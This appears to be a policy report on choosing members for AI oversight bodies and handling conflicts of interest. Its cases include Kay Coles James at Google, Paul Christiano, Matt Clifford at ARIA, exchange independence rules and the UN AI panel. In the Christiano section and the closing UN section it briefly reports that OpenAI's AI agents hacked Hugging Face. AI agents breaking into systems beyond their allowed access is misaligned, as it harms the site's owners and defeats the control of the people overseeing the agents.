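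People who serve beside a controversial member may also worry about complicity. The petitioners argued that Google's choice "elevates and endorses" James's views, and an adviser who agreed might have felt that staying would lend his name to those views. Acquisti left without giving his reasons, while Bryson stayed because she thought she could do more good inside. Lepora and Goodin's approach allows both choices, since they accept that some involvement in a wrong can be justified by the good it does.

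### The trust of the people affected

The petitioners' best argument was about trust. Google wanted outside advice on technologies that can harm some groups more than others, and the council would have needed to hear from those groups to give it. A transgender traveller whom a scanner keeps misidentifying would probably not want to describe the problem to an adviser who had publicly called transgender women "biological males". The council had no powers, so its reputation was most of what it could offer. A member whom the affected people will not talk to reduces the council's value, even if she is able and courteous in meetings.

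But different people trust different members. Conservatives use Google's products too, and James's own organisation relied on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience. Some conservatives already suspected the company of treating them unfairly, and it gave them another reason when it dropped the council after a staff petition. A council with no conservative on it might have pleased Google's employees but had no credibility with many conservatives.

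Petitions are also a crude measure of trust. The 2,476 employees who signed were about one in 40 of the roughly 100,000 people then working for Google's parent company. Others may have agreed or disagreed with the petition but been afraid to say so. If selectors drop anyone who attracts a large enough petition, the best-organised group gets a veto over appointments.

Selectors can apply the test for perceived conflicts of interest and ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would distrust the candidate in this role. Transgender people's distrust of James was reasonable by this test because it rested on her own public statements about them. At NIST, it would also be reasonable to distrust an appointment that managers had reportedly hurried through in secret. It would not be reasonable to distrust Christiano merely because Bankman-Fried had supported the same movement, and the right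 response to that concern is to explain the facts to staff and go ahead with the appointment.

### The cost of excluding unpopular views

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question know little of that, and that they need to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them. This matters for an advisory body because members who agree with one another miss objections that critics will raise once a product is on sale. If nobody at Google could explain why a religious conservative might object to a feature, the company needed an adviser who could.

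Penny Nance, a conservative campaigner, argued in a Fox News opinion piece that if Google disqualified James, it would have to disqualify anyone with traditional Christian views on marriage. This overstates the petitioners' case, because they objected to James's public positions on transgender people and immigrants and did not propose a test of private belief. But Google never stated a narrower rule, so an employee with traditional beliefs could reasonably have wondered which views would disqualify someone.

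Selectors who want to reject a candidate for their views should write their reason as a one-sentence rule and list who else it would exclude. This is the best protection against excluding too many people. The rule "Has campaigned against legal protection for people this council will advise on" excludes some politicians and clergy but leaves most conservatives eligible. "Holds views that many staff find offensive" could exclude almost anyone, depending on the staff.

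Selectors should be equally precise about the breadth they want. Walker's announcement described James as an expert in public policy and listed no work on AI. Google could have invited her think tank's technology specialist, the colleague who later defended her. He would have brought conservative arguments about AI itself. Some employees would have protested against anyone from the Heritage Foundation, but Google could have explained his role much more easily.

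Seats are limited, so choosing a member to add one kind of breadth leaves less room for others. Google's eight-member advisory council had one philosopher and nobody Google presented as speaking for the people AI systems most often fail. Selectors who defend a controversial choice by citing diversity of thought should be ready to show that they also looked for it in their other choices.

### Five questions about a tie

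The table sets out five questions that help to separate a serious objection from a merely embarrassing one.

| Question | James at Google | Christiano at the AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person know? | Her own statements and the policies of the body she led | The movement's priorities. Nothing suggests he knew of the fraud at FTX |
| How close and recent was the tie? | Sitting president of the think tank | Long-standing and current, but he did not lead the movement |
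| Did money flow? | She was the think tank's paid head | FTX's foundation had given a grant to his nonprofit |
| Does it bear on the role? | Yes, for facial recognition and fairness | Yes, for deciding which risks to test first |
| How did the person answer for it? | Called the accusations false and her critics intolerant | His nonprofit promised to return the grant |

The financial ties in these cases mean different things. James's salary rewarded her for promoting the positions that employees objected to, although she had probably taken the job because she believed in them. The $1.25 million grant went to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Christiano founded. After FTX collapsed, the centre announced that it would return the money because it morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. That is close to the best possible response to tainted funding, and it is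 better evidence of character than never having received any. Some critics of the UN's AI panel have also objected to members' ties to funders, and those ties too should be judged by whether the money gives someone a continuing reason to please its source.

Selectors should give the most weight to whether a view or association bears on the role. To judge this, they can imagine the candidate in a different position. James's statements about transgender people would hardly matter on a rural broadband panel. Christiano's priorities would matter more on a committee that divides research money between present-day bias and future catastrophe than they did at an institute with several leaders and a written mandate that included weapons risks. A tie that would count against someone in any role probably involves serious misconduct, and selectors should have found it when they checked the candidate's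 record.

Selectors should ask candidates to respond to concerns about their views or associations before the announcement, while there is time to consider the response. Google could have asked James how she would advise it on software that misidentifies transgender people. She might have given a useful answer without changing her mind, such as that software should work for everyone, whatever she thought about the law, and Google could have quoted it. If selectors would accept only a change of view, they are testing for agreement and should say so.

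Google had sufficient grounds to choose somebody else, because James's public positions were current, her own and relevant to the council's agenda. But it handled the matter badly by not considering those positions until thousands of employees had raised them. Raimondo had good grounds to appoint Christiano, and the best complaint against her department is about how it hired him. The case against Burns was the weakest of the three if, as the Post reported, the White House removed him simply for having worked at Anthropic.

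### Where reasonable judges would still differ

Some people will draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts about James. They may think that an adviser with one vote in eight and no power can do little harm, and that hearing her views was worth some anger among staff. Others believe that by giving her a public seat, the company tells transgender employees that it regards their status as open to debate, which is a harm whatever advice she gives. More research on James would not settle this, because it depends on how much a seat honours the person who holds it.

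The disagreement about Christiano is partly about whether AI takeover is a plausible danger. A scientist who considers it speculation will see his interest in it as a bias that could distort an agency built on measurement. Someone who finds it plausible will see that interest as a qualification, and may think a candidate who lacks it is biased. Selectors have to favour one of these views when they choose one person to run safety testing, but they can instead choose several leaders who disagree.

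People assessing a candidate can also disagree about how much of an organisation's record its leader should answer for. James did not write every Heritage paper on immigration, and a president may defend a position that she would have argued less harshly herself. Holding leaders responsible for everything their organisations publish would make the heads of large institutions almost impossible to appoint. Ignoring that record would let people run an organisation for years and then disown its work when they want a seat elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to hold leaders to the positions they announced, defended or had the power to change, and to ask them directly about the others.

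## Finding and judging conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest are usually easier to establish than whether a candidate's beliefs should disqualify them, since a shareholding or a salary either exists or does not. Choosing the remedy is harder. If it is too weak, outsiders stop trusting the overseer, and if it is too strong, the organisation loses a qualified person for little gain. In the summer of 2026 the British government had a month to choose a remedy for the chair of its research agency, who was about to join Anthropic. The remedy it chose lasted less than a week after becoming public.

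### Finding the conflicts

Most conflicts come to light because the candidate declares them. The EU's form for its scientific panel, which covers five years of jobs, advisory posts and research funding, is a sensible starting point. But candidates can fill in such a form honestly and still leave out something important.

Besides shares, someone who has worked at an AI company may hold options to buy stock at an old price, or stock that becomes theirs only on a future date. Candidates should list all of this equity, including anything in a spouse's name or a family trust, with a rough value. Selectors need the value because a stake worth a week's pay is unlikely to sway anyone, while one that makes up most of a person's wealth probably will.

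A CV lists past and present jobs, so a declaration is most useful for future ones. A member negotiating a job with a company has a reason to please it months before any announcement. Members should therefore have to declare job talks as soon as they become serious.

Grants often reach researchers through a university or a nonprofit. FTX's money went to the research centre Paul Christiano founded, and a form covering only personal income would have missed it. Candidates should name the original funder and say what share of their group's budget it provides.

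Family is the most precisely defined category. The New York Stock Exchange counts spouses, parents, children, siblings, most in-laws and anyone who shares the person's home, except domestic staff. It does not count friends who live elsewhere. Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, lived together in the mid-2010s, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Under the exchange's definition, they would have counted as family then, but probably not after one of them moved out. Selectors can cover friendships by adding an open question, such as whose success or embarrassment at the company would matter to the candidate personally.

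Seats on other boards can create a conflict of duty even if they are unpaid. The candidate should list them, along with any subject on which the other organisation's interests differ from those of the AI organisation.

Someone other than the candidate should then check the form against company registers, stock-exchange filings, funders' published grant lists and the acknowledgements in the candidate's papers. Members should update the form every year and within days of any change.

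### Independence tests and what they measure

An independence test is a rule for deciding whether a person's ties are too strong for a particular seat. The best-known tests are those of the stock exchanges. NYSE requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The company's board must decide that each of them has no "material relationship" with the company, and some ties rule a person out whatever the board thinks. Under the main ones, a director is not independent if:

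- they have worked for the company in the past three years, or a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time;
- they or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years, apart from directors' fees, pensions and a relative's ordinary wages;
- they work for a business, or a close relative is an executive officer of one, that paid the company or received from it more than $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the past three years.

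The 2% rule tests how much a director's employer depends on the company. Suppose an AI company buys $700 million of computing a year from a cloud provider with revenue of $40 billion. The limit is 2% of the provider's revenue, or $800 million, so one of the provider's executives could still count as independent, even if the provider has its own plans for the AI company. If the AI company spent $1.5 million at a consultancy with revenue of $10 million, the rule's minimum limit of $1 million would apply, and none of the consultancy's staff could count as independent.

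Donations to nonprofits do not count as payments under this rule, although a company must disclose large ones if an independent director runs the nonprofit. An AI company could give $900,000 a year to a nonprofit with an income of $20 million, or 4.5% of that income, without having to disclose it. Many likely candidates for AI oversight run nonprofits, so selectors who borrow the exchange's rules should close this gap.

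The exchange also does not treat a large shareholding alone as disqualifying, because its concern is "independence from management". That test is reasonable at an ordinary company, where a large shareholder has good reason to watch the managers closely, but it is wrong for a seat meant to protect the public from a company's pursuit of profit. Anthropic instead requires its trustees to be "financially disinterested".

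SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, shows how much the exchanges' independence tests allow. It trades on Nasdaq, which has similar rules. After Roelof Botha joined the board in the summer, SpaceX counted six of its nine directors as independent, although a member of Botha's family had worked there since January 2025. Botha himself had no financial stake in the company. The Next Web's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO* called this "a narrow, legal sort of independence".

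Companies controlled by someone else can also skip some of the rules, as Anthropic does. SpaceX planned to use the exemption for the committee that helps choose its directors and set their pay, according to its *S-1/A*, a filing for its share sale. One of the committee's three expected members was Antonio Gracias, whom the filing did not list as independent. SpaceX or its affiliates had guaranteed about $20.2 billion of leases linked to his investment firm, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. Large investors raised the exemptions with SpaceX's board in a letter, the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026).

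| Seat | Who applies the test | Ties it rules out | Ties it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director of a listed company (NYSE) | The company's board, within fixed limits | Recent jobs at the company, large payments from it | Large shareholdings, a job at a rival |
| Independent director of OpenAI's commercial company | That company's board | Jobs at the company, and anything the board thinks could compromise judgement | Whatever the board thinks harmless |
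| Anthropic trustee | Sitting trustees, who elect new ones | A financial interest in Anthropic | Friendships, an employer that works on AI policy |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Current jobs and contracts with AI providers | Shares and past jobs, case by case |

### OpenAI's commitments of October 2025

OpenAI accepted its test for director independence as part of its restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose in return for commitments from the company. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), most of the commercial company's directors must be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that the company's own board determines could compromise their judgement. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.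 This committee rule is stricter than the requirements for SpaceX or Anthropic because OpenAI did not keep an exemption for controlled companies.

The weak point is that OpenAI's board decides whether its own members are independent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) expressed concern that the board would read the independence standard too narrowly, and objected that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other organisations. Boards of listed companies judge their own members too, but stock exchange rules prevent them from overlooking a payment of $120,000 or a job at the company that ended two years ago. The agreement sets no such numerical limits for OpenAI. Its board could adopt the exchange's limits as a minimum and have the nonprofit's separate directors confirm each decision.

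At first Zico Kolter was the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required the nonprofit to have two such directors within a year. It met this requirement about seven weeks early, when Christiano joined its board in September 2026.

The attorneys general handled the remaining overlap by changing the directors' duties. On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Directors who sit on both boards also take yearly training on their duties to each. The commercial company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so an employee of the company helps teach directors when they must put the nonprofit first. These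 rules make bad decisions easier to challenge in court, but they don't remove the conflicts of interest.

The nonprofit itself also has a conflict of interest. It owned about 26% of the company at the time, worth some $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution and could bias the safety committee's decisions on releasing models. Directors' declaration forms would not reveal this incentive, because it would exist even if no director owned anything. Checking for it requires reading the organisation's finances as carefully as the candidate's.

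### Five remedies, from mildest to most severe

The mildest way for selectors to handle a known conflict is to have the person declare it to colleagues, who can then allow for it. This is enough for a small or remote interest, such as an old research grant from a company the panel rarely discusses. But declaring an interest can do harm if colleagues assume that someone has already dealt with everything on the register.

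Recusal works when a conflict affects only a few decisions that are easy to recognise in advance. The conflicted member should leave the room and not receive the papers, because a member who gives up only the vote can still persuade the others.

Selling the investment is the best remedy for a purely financial conflict because the body keeps the member's vote. It doesn't resolve conflicts that come from loyalty or friendship, and it may be impractical, since shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Some people would also rather keep the investment and give up the seat, as Reid Hoffman did at OpenAI.

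A board member or adviser who owes duties to two organisations can end that divided duty by leaving one of them, but may still own shares in the former employer or hope to return to it. Leaving is realistic mainly when one role is part-time or when the person clearly prefers one role to the other.

As a last resort, it is right to refuse the appointment when the person would have to miss so much of the work that they could not do the job, or when the body exists to judge the company that employs them. The European Commission refuses AI companies' current staff for the second reason.

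Selectors should normally choose the mildest remedy that would satisfy a reasonable outsider who knew the facts. They should also write down what would make them move to a stronger one, because people find it much easier to agree on a limit before anyone has reached it.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on high-risk research, since 2022. He had also advised two prime ministers and written the government's plan for AI. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, later told Parliament that officials had assessed whether they could reduce the conflict enough for him to stay. In August, with the agreement of the department's most senior civil servant, they settled on measures to reduce it. Clifford would stay out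 of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop anyone from using what he learned at ARIA to benefit the company.

Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. He was to lead the company's work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, and the post was full-time, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* that Anthropic said the role would not conflict with his work at ARIA.

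Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the government, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds is related to AI or uses it. ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, saying the new job might distract from ARIA's work. Stan notes that the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented it as his own choice.

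He stayed until 6 November so that the government could start looking for a successor. For those two months, the department imposed stricter terms:

1. Clifford had to stay out of discussions and decisions, including funding decisions, that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
2. He could not use information from his role as chair to Anthropic's advantage, and he had to keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA also had to avoid sharing sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector inappropriately.
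3. Anthropic was to receive no preferential treatment. ARIA could not agree any partnership with it during the period, and Clifford had to stay out of all papers, discussions and decisions about possible ones.
4. He had to ensure that he neither used the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, nor appeared to.
5. He had to consider whether any public position that Anthropic took could reasonably seem to conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise concerns as early as possible.

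ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these terms, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

The ban on partnerships is the strongest of the five because anyone can check it. It also shifted the burden of the conflict from Clifford to ARIA, which could not make an agreement with a leading AI company for two months because of who its chair was. The duty to watch Anthropic's public positions is the weakest because it asked Clifford, the executive in charge of Anthropic's relations with most of the world's governments, to spot problems in positions he might have helped to write.

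Clifford's new job at Anthropic covered relations with the British government, according to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, a Greek article on the revolving door between politics and technology companies. He would have represented Anthropic to ministers while chairing ARIA, a public body, on their behalf. This was the main difficulty, and no rule about ARIA's meetings could have dealt with it. The government could have thanked him and let him leave without scandal in August, when officials were drafting the mitigations. By his own account, he had completed his first full term that month.

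Onwurah's last question about ARIA was whether a conflict could ever be too significant for recusal, so that the person would have to change roles. McDonald did not answer. In his letter of 18 September, he gave the dates and terms and expressed confidence in them. Officials had considered whether they could mitigate the conflict "sufficiently", which implies that some conflicts could not be mitigated enough, but he gave no threshold or example. He named the code of conduct that officials had followed but did not explain how they reached their conclusion. He asked them to look at ways to strengthen the process. Onwurah had already told reporters that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

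### When recusal empties the role

McDonald could have begun to find an answer by counting agenda items. In an invented example, a panel of nine makes 60 decisions a year about AI models and needs at least five votes for a valid decision. Three members have ties to company A, two to company B and one to company C, while the other three have no ties. Members step out whenever an item concerns a company they have ties to.

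| Subject of the decision | Decisions a year | Members who step out | Votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A only | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Company B only | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Company C only | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| All three companies, such as a shared testing standard | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| None of the three | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Recusal works well enough when a decision concerns one company, because the panel always has at least six votes, although it loses the members who know that company best. Only three members can vote on decisions that affect several companies. That is below the required minimum, so the panel cannot decide a quarter of its business. If the chair waived the minimum, two of those three members could settle a standard for the whole industry.

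The count also shows how much of the job each member can do. A member with ties to company A misses 33 of the 60 decisions, or 55%, and so misses more than half of the job even though everyone has followed the rules. A member with ties to company B misses 45% of the decisions, and one with ties to company C misses 35%.

A stricter rule makes this much worse. Someone with shares in company A gains when the panel restricts company B, so there is a good argument that they should also step out of decisions about competitors. All six members with ties would then miss 51 of the 60 decisions, or 85%. The three remaining members would be too few to decide those validly, so the panel could decide only the nine that concern none of the three companies.

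Selectors can avoid this by counting how many members could vote before they make the appointments. In this example, if two of the six members with ties were replaced by people without any, five members could vote on the shared decisions, just enough to proceed. Substitutes would also help. But a body that regulates a few companies and draws most of its members from them will have too few voters whatever its rules are.

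A chair is harder to replace than an ordinary member, because the chair sets the agenda and deals with the chief executive between meetings. To take another invented example, suppose ARIA's board considered 20 items at a meeting, of which one concerned Anthropic directly and eight concerned AI research. Clifford might have left the room for one item under the August terms, and for as many as eight under the September terms, depending on how he and the officials read "disproportionate benefit". Missing one item would be an inconvenience, but missing eight would leave him unable to chair much of the meeting.

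### Paul Christiano's two moves

Christiano has twice faced a conflict between government work and ties to an AI company, with a different remedy each time. In April 2024 he left Anthropic's trust to join the US AI Safety Institute, so that he would not oversee a company while working for the government that tested it. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and kept his post as a senior technical adviser to the institute's successor.

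He also sits on the Foundation's safety committee and attends the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he will learn a good deal about OpenAI's plans. The Foundation says his recusal in government covers every model evaluation, but Financial News describes a narrower recusal that covers only evaluations involving OpenAI. Under the narrower version, he could help the government test Google's latest model while overseeing one of Google's main competitors. The Foundation's wording rules this out and is the better guide to what he agreed to.

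It is still unclear from the announcement whether shared decisions, like those that stalled the invented panel, count as OpenAI matters. A government standard for testing all advanced models, for example, would affect OpenAI without mentioning it. Counting such decisions may leave Christiano little to advise on, but excluding them would let him help to write rules for a company whose safety he oversees.

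The Foundation also announced no matching recusal rule for his work at OpenAI, though it may have one that it has not published. The safety committee may well discuss how the company should respond to government tests that he helped to design. An organisation that shares a member with a regulator should have such a rule, because the regulator's confidential plans are at least as valuable to the company as the company's are to the regulator.

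Christiano has other ties that he need only declare. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that grew out of his research centre, published an audit of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If the safety committee discusses METR's work, the other members should know about the connection, but there seems little reason for him to leave the room. His job at OpenAI ended in 2021, so it also falls outside the three years that the stock exchange would consider.

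Christiano's position is easier to defend than Clifford's was. He advises a government body rather than leading it, so its work continues when he recuses himself. His seat at OpenAI is on the board of a nonprofit that is supposed to restrain the company, while Clifford's job was to advance Anthropic's interests with governments. But the government gets rather little from the arrangement, and officials have to enforce his recusals. Leaving the advisory post, as he left the trust in 2024, would have been cleaner.

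### Jason Matheny and Donald Harrison

Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 to prevent any conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to a notice from Anthropic. A commenter reproduced the notice under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Recusal would have been a poor remedy for Matheny. He would rarely have had to miss a trust decision, because the trust mainly elects directors and RAND has no stake in who they are. But RAND's researchers advise governments on AI policy that affects Anthropic, and the head of an organisation cannot easily stay out of one of its most prominent subjects. He therefore left the trust, a part-time role, and kept his full-time job at RAND. He did so before anyone had complained, which probably explains why his departure caused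 so little fuss.

Donald Harrison's potential conflict of interest became an actual one because SpaceX's business changed. He joined its board in 2015 as part of Google's investment in what was then a rocket company, and he remained a senior Google executive. After the merger with xAI, SpaceX owned the chatbot Grok, which competes with Google's Gemini. The invented Ruth Tamm's conflict similarly became actual when her panel took on hospitals.

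Before the share sale, SpaceX's board reviewed whether Google's commercial ties and investment impaired the independence of Donald Harrison, a Google executive on the board, according to Business Reporter. It continued to count him as independent, which was consistent with the exchange tests because they concern ties to SpaceX's management, not to its competitors. Harrison resigned on 4 November 2026, nine months after the merger. SpaceX said his decision did not result from a disagreement with the company, while Musk wrote that there were too many conflicts of interest with Google's parent, Alphabet, according to CNA's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board*.

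A possible merger between SpaceX and Tesla was about to create more conflicts. Both companies had set up committees of independent directors to consider it, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections*. Alphabet is SpaceX's largest shareholder after Musk and owns the driverless taxi company Waymo, which competes with Tesla. Musk had not named the committees' members, so outsiders cannot tell whether Harrison was on one. Harrison could not have removed the conflicts by selling the SpaceX shares, because they belonged to his employer. He would have had to stay out of discussions about AI, Tesla and SpaceX's dealings with Google, which were probably the board's most important topics.

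Selectors should repeat the conflict check whenever the organisation enters a new business, as well as when a member takes a new job. SpaceX, for example, could have asked Harrison to leave on the day it bought a direct competitor of Google.

### Whether to tolerate managed conflicts

The argument for tolerating conflicts is that few people know advanced AI well and have no ties to the companies that build it, and a member who misses a third of the decisions can still be useful on the rest. In the invented panel, the member with ties to company C votes on 39 decisions a year and may improve most of them. Appointing people from industry can also raise standards inside companies. Financial News reports this as the favourable view of Christiano's appointment, since his presence may improve OpenAI's safety work.

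A ban on every conflict would also be hard to write. NYSE has more detailed rules than most organisations, but it accepts that nobody can anticipate every circumstance that might signal a conflict, and it leaves much of the judgement to boards.

One argument against relying on recusal is that it depends largely on the member with the conflict. They have to notice that an agenda item affects their company, often from a short title, and they have a reason not to notice. Colleagues offer little protection, because they may be reluctant to rule harshly against the company of someone they have to keep working with.

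Tom Brake, a former MP who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told journalists that someone who takes inside knowledge of AI policy from government to a company soon after leaving gives that company an enormous advantage. Clifford joined Anthropic about a year after leaving Downing Street. Even if he kept every document confidential, he could still know which ministers could be persuaded, and on which issues.

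Managing conflicts of interest cannot address an official's hope of a future job. Financial News lists several people who have moved from government to AI companies, including Dean Ball, who helped to draft the White House's AI plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026. An official who hopes for a similar job next year has nothing to declare or sell. If enough colleagues make the move, a reasonable outsider may start to wonder about the motives of those who have not. The only real remedy is a waiting period after leaving office, which selectors have to put in the appointment letter because few people will agree to one once they have a job offer.

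The case for tolerating a conflict of interest is convincing when the person is one of many members and rarely has to recuse themselves. It is weak for a chair or sole decision-maker, and weakest for anyone currently paid by a company that the body funds or judges. Full-time employment alone probably made Clifford's position untenable, whatever the mitigations.

An organisation can settle much of this by setting a limit on recusals in the appointment letter. The letter might require a member who has to recuse themselves from more than a quarter of decisions in any six months to give up one of the two roles, and a chair to do so at a tenth. Having a limit matters more than the exact figures. If Clifford's letter had included one, officials could have spent August checking ARIA's agenda items against it instead of drafting mitigations.

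## What to publish about a selection

The terms on which Matt Clifford stayed on at ARIA are public because a parliamentary committee wrote to the government about them. Most selections never prompt such a letter, so outsiders learn only what the organisation chooses to release, often a name and a paragraph of praise. Publishing more lets people check the choice, but it gives candidates less privacy and may put good ones off.

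### What each item lets outsiders check

| Item | What outsiders can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Whether the appointee fits them | Almost none |
| Who decided | Whether anyone the seat oversees took part in the choice | Small. Names can wait until the appointment, so that nobody lobbies the selectors |
| Shortlist | Whether stronger or more independent candidates lost out | High. Employers learn who was looking for another role, and the losers lose in public |
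| Reasons | Whether the selectors considered the obvious objections | Moderate. Praise for one finalist can imply criticism of another |
| Declarations of interests | Whether a member left something out, and whether their ties bear on the work | Moderate, but high where relatives are concerned |
| Recusals | Whether members stayed out of what they should have, and how much of the job they still do | Small, unless the subject of the meeting is secret |
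| Funders | Whether those who pay for the body have a stake in its findings | Small, though some donors prefer anonymity |

Organisations often withhold information that is easy to publish, and they have little excuse for doing so. In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked about the advisers to the British government's Alignment Project, which funds AI safety research. The question covered their role in funding decisions, the interests they had declared and the arrangements for recusal, as Kahl (2026) recounts in *One Expert, Many Seats*. One of the advisers is Yoshua Bengio, and the project had awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The government replied that the advisers have no part in choosing grants, which is a real safeguard, but it did not address declarations or recusals. Kahl notes that this does not mean there were none. A short published register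 of interests and recusals would have provided this information.

The names on a shortlist should stay private, because figures can provide most of the same information. An organisation can publish how many people it considered, how many it interviewed and how many of the finalists came from sitting members, a search firm or an open call. If Anthropic had published such figures for its trustees, outsiders would know whether the first group came from one circle because the search was narrow or because others declined. Very small categories need care, since "one finalist from Iceland" may identify somebody.

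Declarations need the most thought. In the invented case of Ruth Tamm, a newspaper discovered shares that she had already sold. It would have had no story if a public entry had recorded that she had owned shares worth between £10,000 and £50,000, when she sold them and which application she took no part in. Such an entry gives a range instead of an exact sum. For a relative, it can give the relationship and the kind of employer without a name. The selectors keep the full form.

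### The UN's disclosure rule

Governments rewrote the disclosure rule for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI during the negotiations. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The next draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" when a candidate is nominated and throughout a member's term.

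The rule therefore became stronger but less precise. The resolution covers most potential conflicts by mentioning interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", but candidates are most likely to omit perceived conflicts, even though "all conflicts" might seem to include them. A candidate in Tamm's position, who has sold the shares and feels no pull towards the company, could leave them out in good faith. The adjectives would have reminded her that an outsider might see the matter differently.

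The resolution does not require the members' declarations of interests to be published. Governments had considered publicity, because the draft that made disclosure compulsory also introduced a clause requiring donors' contributions to the panel to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The United Nations presents compulsory disclosure as a safeguard of the panel's impartiality, but if the declarations stay private, that safeguard depends entirely on how well officials review them.

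Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution. A plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out their own. This is a lot of work, but it also gives them some freedom, since nothing in the resolution stops members from publishing their own declarations.

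### The dispute of 2026

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. Within days, Tucker and colleagues argued that it did not establish the panel's independence. The report named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth), but it gave no amounts or conditions and contained no declarations by individual members. The critics called this "not evidence of capture" and said they did not doubt members' integrity. They worried that the report gave most prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, which some of the panel's best-known members study. Without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether it judged these risks to be the most important or had many members who study them.

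They made five proposals:

1. Publish the method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and how the panel treats minority views.
2. Publish summaries of meetings, the evidence submitted and the replies to experts' comments.
3. Present competing views where members disagree, and state how strong the evidence is for each.
4. Publish every member's interests and every funder's contribution, with amounts and conditions, and create a standing committee on conflicts with rules on recusal.
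5. Pay for the panel from pooled or ring-fenced money, and separate its scientific work from its secretariat.

The critics address the first three to the panel and the last two to governments and the UN secretariat. The fourth matters most for judging the selection, and the panel could begin it on its own. The second has a drawback the critics do not discuss. Some members work in countries whose governments would read the minutes closely, and they may speak less freely if the summaries identify them. Summaries without names would avoid most of this problem. Partial disclosure is also normal, and the critics' own disclosure is an example. It states that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and it names the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation as funders of their work, but it does not give the amounts.

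On 25 September Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Kahl said the declarations had been assessed before nomination and that members had agreed to measures such as recusal where necessary. A declaration system that found no conflicts among 40 AI experts would be suspicious, but the public can check how the UN handled the conflicts only if it knows which members have agreed to recuse themselves, and from which matters.

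Such ties are easy to acquire in this field, because a few donors fund much AI safety research and some of them also backed the companies early on. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Both were among the first donors to LawZero, and Bengio co-chairs the UN panel. LawZero was open about these donations. The tie belongs on a declaration form, but it is very weak evidence about anything the panel has written.

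To show bias, a critic would need to connect a tie to a passage in the panel's work. Here even the direction of the supposed bias is unclear. Tallinn's investment might incline a grateful researcher to go easy on Anthropic, while his fears might incline the same researcher to stress catastrophe, which would hardly help Anthropic's reputation. In September the panel published a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical fault in the model. A reader who suspects the donors could see their influence in that, but researchers who have worried about misaligned AI for years would probably have written the same brief without them.

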